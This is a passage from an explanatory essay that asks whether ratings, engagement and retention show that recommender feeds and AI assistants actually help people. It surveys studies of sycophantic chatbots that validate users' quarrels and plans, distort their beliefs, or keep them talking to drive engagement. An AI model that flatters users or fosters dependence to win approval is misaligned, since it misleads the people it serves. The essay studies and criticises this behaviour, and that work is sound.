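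One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Let a round of calm music be worth 10 to this listener and a round of the singer 8, and suppose that the singer keeps them listening twice as long. A service that maximizes listening time will play the singer. If the listener always accepts, they get 8 every round. If they refuse, they get nothing this round, but the service realizes its mistake and they get 10 in every later round. When the listener discounts each round by a factor γ relative to the one before, the two totals are:

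Accept: 8/(1−γ)

Refuse: 10γ/(1−γ)

Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8, which corresponds to planning more than five rounds ahead. In general, the listener has to look more than *r*(calm) / (*r*(calm) − *r*(singer)) rounds ahead, where *r* is the value of a round. The closer the two values are, the further ahead the listener has to look. If the singer were worth 9, this would be more than ten rounds. A listener who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the singer every time, so the service keeps playing what suits it.

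The case is difficult when so many other people like the singer that the service plays them by default. If enough listeners want calm music at work and would refuse anything else, the service starts with calm music and nobody has to give up a round.

A listener gives up less to steer the service if it has a button for showing disinterest, even if pressing the button is a small nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers the listener's payoff by 0.5. They can now identify themselves by pressing it, and still accept the singer a little less than half the time. If they accepted the singer more often, the service would do better by continuing to play the singer. With the button, the signalling round is worth about 3.5 to the listener instead of nothing, and they need to look only 3.25 rounds ahead instead of five.

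Real users probably have a harder time than this, since Shirali assumes that they know what each item is worth to them and that the system interprets their refusals perfectly. Many services already have such buttons, but Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of users touch any control over ranking apart from following accounts. As with the pension plans, the default mattered far more than people's considered views. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default.

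### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, how it made them feel and, if it was political, whether it attacked the other side.

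Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. But the participants rated the tweets it chose only slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets lower than the most recent ones, by 0.18. The tweets it chose also sounded angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

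Readers felt angrier, and also a little happier, after seeing what the ranking algorithm chose. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less anger. They reasoned that companies test their rankings for retention and that people return to things that make them feel good.

As a remedy, the researchers tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. From the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged, they kept the ten with the most favorable answers. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

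The finding comes from a small pool of tweets. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the twenty, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. In a further version, the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced the hostile content without showing readers more of their own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Even so, the result is a reason not to equate a user's survey answers with their interests. People may be better off hearing an opponent's criticism, or a remark about the cost of drivers, even if they don't want to hear it.

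### Ranking on something other than engagement

Engagement has value as a guide. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking posts by engagement keeps people coming back, compared with showing them in order of time. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. The platforms at the workshop were asking what to add to engagement.

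Many recommender systems add scores for quality, such as whether a post is clickbait or spam. Participants generally believed that many of these scores raise retention in the long run, even where they reduce clicks at first. Facebook kept one group of users on a ranking with fewer such scores. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar pattern with tabloid videos.

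People disagree about how often quality and engagement conflict. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as posts get closer to breaking Facebook's rules, people engage with them more, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that such material is more engaging on average, and it says flat-earth videos get far fewer views than others. Both companies may be right about their own products. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because when a system already demotes bad posts, the ones they can see aren't a fair sample.

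Five of the seven platforms were using surveys about single items, such as "Is this post worth your time?" The platforms predict how everyone else would answer, and one put the typical correlation between prediction and answer at about 0.2. That accounts for about 4% of the variation, so the predictions are a poor guide to how any one person would rate any one post. They can still make a difference across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

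Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When asked whether something was worth their time, people tend to answer with a four or a five, because almost everything is worth somebody's time. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding", which lets people make finer distinctions among the things they liked. A company can also choose a question because it produces the answers the company wants. Former Facebook employees have said that it asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but the company had decided what it wanted to demote before it asked users.

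Negative feedback was rare but valuable. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook ranked posts using a model trained on small negative signals, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common.

Changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that the platforms have no effect on these measures, partly because the experiments leave out publishers. Much of their evidence comes from company staff describing private results, so outsiders can't check it.

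### How far the comparison with assistants goes

A recommender can only choose from what other people have made. Facebook's feed got angrier because publishers noticed what the ranking rewarded and wrote more of it. An assistant writes its own answers, so when a company trains it on approval, the answers change directly, without publishers having to adapt first. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform that picks from a vast supply of content to a host who can bioengineer the potato chips served to guests, and the comparison fits an assistant even better.

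But the company can also change what its assistant writes, whereas YouTube can't insert a correction into a flat-earth video and can only show it to fewer people. An assistant can praise the menu in the lunch plan and then explain that the plan leaves out the cost of drivers. A user might like that nearly as much as answer A, and would be much better off with it. Some of the conflict between pleasing people and helping them comes from having to choose from a fixed stock of items, which an assistant doesn't have to do.

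Many of the tasks people bring to an assistant also have an end point. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula wants to get it and leave, so the risk is the padded feed in the table, where the assistant takes ten messages to do what it could have done in one. Shirali makes a similar distinction between a student, who may benefit from a long conversation with a chatbot, and an engineer, who needs a quick answer. When a task has an end point, the company can also check the result, such as whether the formula works. Conversation for its own sake has no such end point and is much closer to a feed. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if that delays their progress.

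The model of two selves doesn't cover the user with the lunch plan. In the model, the reflective self knows what the content is worth on average and would leave if it could. People who stay up late watching videos often know by midnight that they have wasted the evening, and a survey would pick that up. But the user who gets answer A has thought the plan over rather than given in to an impulse, believes it is good, and would give the answer five stars. This user is much more like the contented viewer of flat-earth videos. For those videos, YouTube stopped relying on viewers' opinions and paid people to check the facts. An assistant's answers are harder to check because it writes a new one each time, often about a plan that nobody else has seen.

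How a company earns its money also matters, though less than one might hope. Advertising pays for viewing time. A subscriber pays the same fee for five messages or five hundred, and the five hundred cost the company more to answer, so it has less reason to want long conversations. But it does want subscribers to renew, and because renewals come in slowly and reveal little about any single recommendation, it also looks for quicker signals, such as whether someone finished a show. Netflix relied on subscriptions in 2017 and still trusted what members watched over their ratings. Some chatbots, as Shirali points out, charge for each call, so longer conversations bring in more money.

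A company with no reason to want longer visits would still have to tell the feeds in the table apart. The company Kleinberg and colleagues describe earned nothing from the extra viewing, and it could see only that people viewed nine items instead of six.

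## Do people rate flattering and agreeable answers more highly?

One user's thumbs-up for answer A to the lunch plan doesn't show whether people in general reward that kind of answer. Testing this requires giving similar people different answers to similar problems and comparing the ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which used quarrels instead of business plans in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. On average, people gave somewhat higher ratings to answers that told them they were in the right. Those answers also left them less willing to make up with the other person.

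### How often assistants take the user's side

Earlier research mostly treated sycophancy as agreement with a checkable claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues study *social sycophancy*, in which an assistant affirms the user, including their actions and self-image. An assistant can do this even while disagreeing with what the user wrote, for example by telling a user who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

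Before the experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. One of the three collections of text they used came from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong.

| Collection | Number of texts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models, on average |
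|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | no figure | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarize these results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure is a gap in percentage points, though it reads like a relative increase, which would raise the human rate of 39% only to 58%. On the requests for advice, they give each model's lead as its difference from the 39% baseline, and the average difference is 48 points, so the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did. The 49 appears to be the average of the results for the three collections, which were 48, 51 and 47. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits*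 reports that chatbots were "almost 50% more sycophantic" than people, which makes the gap on ordinary advice sound smaller than it was.

These rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that means 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice, so assistants don't approve of 87% of everything people tell them. The rate for Reddit readers is 0% by design, because Cheng and colleagues picked posts whose writers had lost the vote. Reddit readers also have their own norms, but the finding held when the researchers used online workers' judgements instead.

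### Three experiments with quarrels

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people each imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy over Christmas at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Reddit readers had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the posters. Each participant read one reply, which either approved or disapproved of what they had done in the quarrel. They then wrote a message to the other person and answered questions about the quarrel and the reply. The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the second varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI.

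In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants did.

The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on scales that run up to 7.

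| What participants reported | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
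| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people felt 25% more in the right after approving answers than after disapproving ones, and were 10% less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where people felt 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to take these steps. Across the experiments, people rated approving answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third, they also trusted the assistant's ability 6–8% more and its integrity 6–9% more, and their intention to use it again was 13% higher.

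The messages that participants wrote showed a similar pattern, with 75% apologizing or admitting fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50% after an approving one. One likely reason is that approving answers less often mentioned the other person in the quarrel or considered their point of view.

In the live chat, approval changed people's view of the quarrel about twice as much as their view of the answer's quality. A company that collected only quality ratings would see them rise by about half a point, but would miss the change in how people viewed the quarrel.

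An answer can influence people even when they rate it lower. In the second experiment, participants who thought an AI had written a reply rated it lower, trusted it less and were less inclined to return than those who thought a person had written the same words. But the reply changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more, and people often described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

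Being less willing to apologize may or may not be a loss, depending on who was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, the Reddit verdict gives some reason to think the character the participant imagined being was at fault. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real quarrels discussed in the live chat, and participants were assigned a chatbot at random. So the disapproving chatbot probably criticized some people who had done nothing wrong, and a few of the apologies it encouraged may have been unnecessary.

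### What the agreeable answer was up against

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response to the experiments in the same journal, *Science*, accepts that they establish a causal link. It also agrees that optimizing for satisfaction may push models towards agreement when disagreement would serve users better. But it says questions remain about the experiments' methods and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues raise several themselves. Their participants were all in the United States and fluent in English, and people elsewhere may react differently to approval. More importantly, the experiments had no neutral condition, only approval and disapproval.

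Suppose, with invented figures, that people rate an approving answer 5.5 and a disapproving one 5. If they would also rate a neutral answer 5, they reward approval, and an assistant can raise its ratings by flattering them. If they would rate a neutral answer 5.5, they only dislike disapproval, and an assistant could stop taking sides without lowering its ratings. The experiments don't show which is true, and a neutral condition might not have settled it, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral answers as quiet approval.

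Each participant in the experiments also saw only one kind of answer, so the results resemble thumbs-up ratings more than choices between two answers side by side. Someone who saw both answers to the lunch plan would learn about the cost of drivers from answer B, and might then think less of answer A. Intention to return is also only a participant's prediction, made right after a single conversation.

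Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behavior.

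People found the validating chatbot more appealing than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot was similar to the validating one in appeal, enjoyment and how much thought people put in, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that their approving chatbot behaved much like commercial ones. Because of this similarity, the default chatbot can't serve as the neutral condition the study lacked.

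Lee gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much enjoyment people gave up for the extra learning. Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and those who are challenged may write more only because they have something to rebut. Lee notes that the experiment covered one topic and one conversation, and that a challenging chatbot might earn more trust over months of use.

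Cheng and colleagues tested models that are no longer current. Anthropic says sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models, though it hasn't disappeared. Hall and Hart's result suggests that at least one popular assistant still leaned towards validation when they ran their experiment.

People act on this kind of advice. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey doesn't show whether the advice was agreeable or whether the decisions were bad.

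### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied Claude's conversations with people who had real problems of their own, and found that troubling conversations received above-average ratings. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit their job. Claude could give them a false idea of their suitability for other work. It could lead them to put salary or job titles above the creative work they care about more. Or they could send, unchanged, a cover letter Claude wrote that leaves out what motivates them.

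Under this definition, a person can follow advice and still be empowered. Someone who defers to a good doctor, or forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS, hasn't lost anything the definition covers. The lunch plan fits the first part of the definition because the user comes away with a false belief about whether the business can make money.

A transcript rarely shows what a user's values are or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the grades that the researchers compared with human ones were within one level, though this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

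Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind of distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

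Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and it seldom made things up. Users usually asked for this validation, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back on the answer. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because people also hand over their judgement voluntarily.

In the separate sample of rated conversations, the thumbs-up share was below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, but not where they had adopted false beliefs. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers identified these cases, so it doesn't necessarily show that people approve at first and regret it later.

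One sign of a distorted action was regret. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then told Claude that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Users who write that are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The signs of an adopted false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are likely to come with a thumbs-up. So the ratings partly repeat what the users had already said in the conversation.

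Even so, the false beliefs are worrying. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then appeared to end relationships or send confrontational messages because of these beliefs. Most still held them when the conversation ended. Asking these users for a delayed rating might not help much, because they may never find out they were wrong.

The data also can't show that validation caused the higher ratings. Users who give a whole conversation a thumbs-up might be rating an hour of useful help rather than the one flattering answer in it, and people who come to an assistant for reassurance may rate it highly whatever it tells them. Sharma and colleagues did check whether the topic explained the result, and found the same pattern across topics.

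The group of people who rate conversations may also change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become more validating, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have sent fewer complaints about them, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the total. The researchers can't separate these explanations.

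The ratings count against the idea that users reliably notice such conversations and rate them lower. Sharma and colleagues argue that if people found them unpleasant, the ratings should have been lower.

### What a preference model rewards

Companies don't have to train on thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a standard preference model, of the kind developers use in training, would favor disempowering answers as users seemed to in their ratings. The model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

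The study started with 3,600 invented conversations in which the user's last message gave the assistant an opening to validate a doubtful claim or make a decision for the user. It kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model labelled every answer as disempowering or not.

The test used *best-of-N sampling*, in which the preference model scores N answers and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. The larger N is, the more the preference model's scoring affects the result. The researchers compared the standard preference model with two artificial ones, one that avoided disempowering answers whenever it could and one that always chose them.

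Suppose that a share *p* of the answers to every prompt is disempowering. The share among the answers that each preference model selects would then be:

Always avoids: pᴺ

Indifferent: p

Always chooses: 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The first model selects a disempowering answer only when all N answers are disempowering, and the last does so whenever at least one is. If *p* were 40% and N were 4, the three models would select a disempowering answer about 3%, 40% and 87% of the time.

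Much like the indifferent model, the standard preference model didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers as N grew. It didn't favor these answers the way users who rate conversations apparently do, perhaps because its training also rewarded honesty and harmlessness. But it didn't discourage them either, so a developer who relied on it would have no reason to expect the problem to shrink.

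The test's prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result may not hold for ordinary use. The model that labelled the answers was also inconsistent, and sometimes gave different labels to two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

The labels also depend on a debatable standard. If a user asked Claude to make a value judgement for them, a direct answer counted as disempowering, while a refusal or a question about the user's own values did not. Someone who asks whether to forgive a friend may want a straight answer and benefit from it, so it isn't obviously a mistake for a preference model to sometimes score that answer higher.

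### When flattery puts people off

Users object to flattery when it becomes obvious, as many did after a ChatGPT update in April 2025, which is evidence against the idea that more flattery always earns more approval. But users can only rate an answer lower for flattery if they notice it, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the approving chatbot was being fair. A developer who removes only the flattery that draws complaints may leave in the kind that users mistake for an honest opinion.

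Some people enjoy flattery even when they recognize it. The title of the TechRadar article comes from one such user, but the article's writer calls flattery the thing they dislike most about AI. An average rating hides such differences, because two users who both recognize the flattery can give the same compliment opposite ratings.

### Warmth without agreement

An assistant can be friendly without agreeing. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, half the approving replies and half the disapproving ones had a warm, casual tone, and the rest had a neutral one. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Its only clear effect was that approval raised trust in the assistant's integrity less when the reply was warm.

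Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to reduce the harm from sycophancy. Answer A would still mislead the user about the lunch plan if its tone were colder. The result also suggests that a developer can make criticism kinder without weakening it. A warm version of answer B could praise the menu and still point out that the plan loses money on every order.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). A conversational manner made people less likely to think of the chatbot as a machine without human intuition. A developer who replaced flattery with a friendly manner might therefore keep the high ratings, but users would still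 have a poor reason to trust the answers.

### When validation helps

Some people turn to a chatbot for comfort rather than help with a decision. Lee notes that a chatbot that starts by challenging them after a hard day may be accurate but cruel. A specialist TechRadar interviewed says that validation can help people accept their experiences and acknowledge their pain, but becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behavior. In CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person* (2026), psychology researchers argue that AI, used carefully, could help people get better at supporting one another.

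High ratings for a sympathetic answer may therefore reflect a real benefit. If the lunch business fails and the user says they feel stupid, an assistant can kindly and truthfully say that anyone would be upset. That differs from telling them beforehand that they are right to resign. Cheng and colleagues' measure of sycophancy mostly captures this difference, since it counts approval of what someone did or plans to do and leaves out answers that take no clear side.

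Users may not notice the difference, though. Participants often took neutral answers as approval, and someone fed up with their job could easily take sympathy as encouragement to quit. An assistant that comforts them before they resign would still need to mention the drivers.

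## Is heavier use a sign that an assistant helps?

A company that distrusts ratings has good reason to look at retention instead. Coming back the next week takes more of a user's time than giving a thumbs-up, and by then the user may have tried the assistant's advice and found out whether it worked. One flattering answer can win a good rating, but it seems much less likely to bring someone back for months if the assistant's recipes fail and its formulas break.

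*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) judged a recommender system by how far people browsed and how many days passed before they returned. Its simulation assumed that satisfied users would browse more and use the system more often. That assumption can fail for an assistant even when everyone behaves sensibly.

### One visit or four

Suppose the user with the lunch plan wants a spreadsheet formula that adds the cost of drivers to each order. A quick assistant gets it right on the first visit. A slow one gives a formula that breaks whenever a driver makes two stops, and the user has to come back on three more days before it works. With four messages a visit, the first week looks like this:

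| Measure | Quick assistant | Slow assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1 | 4 |
| Messages | 4 | 16 |
| Returned within the week | No | Yes |
| Problems solved | 1 | 1 |

The slow assistant scores higher on every measure of engagement, and a seven-day A/B test would favor it. Over a longer period, the quick assistant may catch up, because people bring more problems to an assistant they trust. Total visits equal the number of problems multiplied by the visits each one takes. If a user brings the quick assistant a new problem every week for four weeks and each takes one visit, but gives up on the slow assistant after spending four visits on the first problem, both assistants get four visits, though the quick one has solved four problems and the slow one has solved one.

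Counting the weeks in which the user visited would work better here, since the quick assistant would score four and the slow one only one. But the slow assistant would also score four if its four visits had fallen in different weeks. And some people have only one problem, so they stop using the quick assistant after a single visit because it has done everything they wanted.

### Other reasons to come back

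Users can return to an assistant for several reasons that have little to do with benefit, such as an unsolved problem. Each reason predicts something a company could look for.

| Why people return | What a company would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The assistant helps | New problems on later visits, and better results for people with access than for similar people without it |
| Habit | Use that grows with repetition, even if the answers get no better, and that drops after an enforced break |
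| Dependence | A growing wish to return while enjoyment or benefit stays flat or falls, and distress at losing access |
| Unsolved problems | The same request again and again, until someone solves it |
| Lack of alternatives | Heavy use by people with nowhere else to turn, which falls when they find other help |

These explanations overlap, and some can be true even when the assistant helps. A person might check their budget with an assistant every evening out of habit and be better off for it. An isolated person might benefit a lot from an assistant and still prefer a friend.

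The phone experiment found signs of habit in people's use of social media, and *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) may show something related with assistants. In that study, 992 people talked with an assistant about relationships once a day for five days. Some got an assistant that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a survey, and others got one that knew nothing about them. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed more than this personal knowledge did. People may grow attached to whatever they use daily, but they may also learn to ask better questions. The study paid participants to return, so it can't show whether they would have come back unprompted.

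*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, argues that a chatbot can prolong a user's problem by affirming their view and ending with an invitation to keep talking. Heavier use may then reflect a problem that remains unsolved. One participant concluded after months of use that the chatbot would validate them "no matter what I was going to say". Another wished it would "fight with me a little bit more". Interviews like these can't show how common the experience is, or whether a more argumentative chatbot would have solved anything sooner.

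### The OpenAI and MIT study

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports two projects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In one, OpenAI surveyed 4,076 people who already used ChatGPT's voice mode. Of these, 1,743 were "power users" who had ranked among the day's 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode at least once. Power users were slightly more likely than the others to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. Automated analysis also showed that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, so an average over all users could easily hide what happens to these people.

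The other project was a 28-day trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice of topic. They did not randomize how long people used ChatGPT. Most participants used it for little more than the minimum time, while a few used it for far longer.

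OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the participants who used ChatGPT most socialized less by the end of the study and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Longer use was also associated with greater loneliness. The paper says that these correlations are not causal. People who were already lonely or having a bad month may have turned to ChatGPT more.

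The randomized comparisons gave much weaker results. Phang and colleagues reported that voice users did better than text users after adjusting for time spent. But participants chose how long to talk, and that choice may have depended on whether they used voice or text, so the adjustment can undo the balance that random assignment creates. The October 2025 revision of the full account of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

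The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it, since every group had it. By the end of the month, participants were on average less lonely but also socialized less, and both changes might have happened without ChatGPT. More than 60% of the recruits didn't complete the study, and they may have differed from those who did.

The trial undermines minutes of use as a measure of success, because a company that looked only at minutes would have counted its most dependent users among its most satisfied. It doesn't establish that heavy use is harmful.

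### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience (enjoying it) from *wanting* it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while liking it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this could happen with AI.

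The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion and expressed personal interest in the user, while the least were cold and formal. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use different versions for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares relationship-seeking versions with relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

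| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful the AI was | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 |

After four weeks, the two groups' emotional and social health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires, showed no clear difference either.

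The fall from 11 points to 4 supports waiting. A company that compared these versions on the first day would overestimate how much people enjoy the warmer ones in the long run. But even if it waited, it might still keep them, because people still wanted AI companionship more after using them.

Kirk and colleagues also tracked how much each person liked and wanted the AI over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. The AI's warmth explains only a small part of that last group. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of conversations, which rose mainly in the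 final week, when people were about to lose access. Since the trial required daily sessions, it measured how people felt about returning, not whether they would have returned on their own.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss personal and emotional matters with an AI and others to discuss British politics. The first group came to rely on the AI more, by about 9 points, but ended the month in worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. That difference is very small, but it is the opposite of what a company would expect if reliance were a sign of benefit.

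### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) add the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to have no AI at all. People found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one, felt more understood by it and were keener to act on its advice. These differences didn't disappear with repeated use.

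Users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social lives, though, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap is small, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the comparison users could now make between the AI and the people in their lives, since the AI made them feel almost as understood as those people did.

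In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them. This complicates the explanation that people use an assistant because they lack alternatives, since the assistant may itself make the alternatives look worse.

The researchers also let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels and choose one to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice. A company that let users pick a style and then counted their visits might learn mostly which style was easiest to talk to.

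### Acting on advice

A person who follows an assistant's advice presumably expects it to help, and might well come back if it does. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British participants talk for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, then a popular model behind ChatGPT. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Each participant had only one conversation, but the researchers checked on them two to three weeks later.

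By the follow-up, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. On a five-point scale of how much better the advice made them feel, people who followed it gave ratings about one point higher than people who didn't. The control group showed the same difference for advice about hobbies, so this difference alone isn't good evidence that the advice about problems worked. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, and at the follow-up there was no clear difference.

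People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is. A broad index of well-being could also miss a concrete benefit, such as a better job application. And because everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, both kinds of conversation could have helped a little. Still, the study shows why a company would need a comparison group before treating users' gratitude and compliance as proof of benefit.

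Giving GPT-4o personal information about its users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved users' well-being at the follow-up. However, the people who got personalized advice still did no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

### What Replika users preferred

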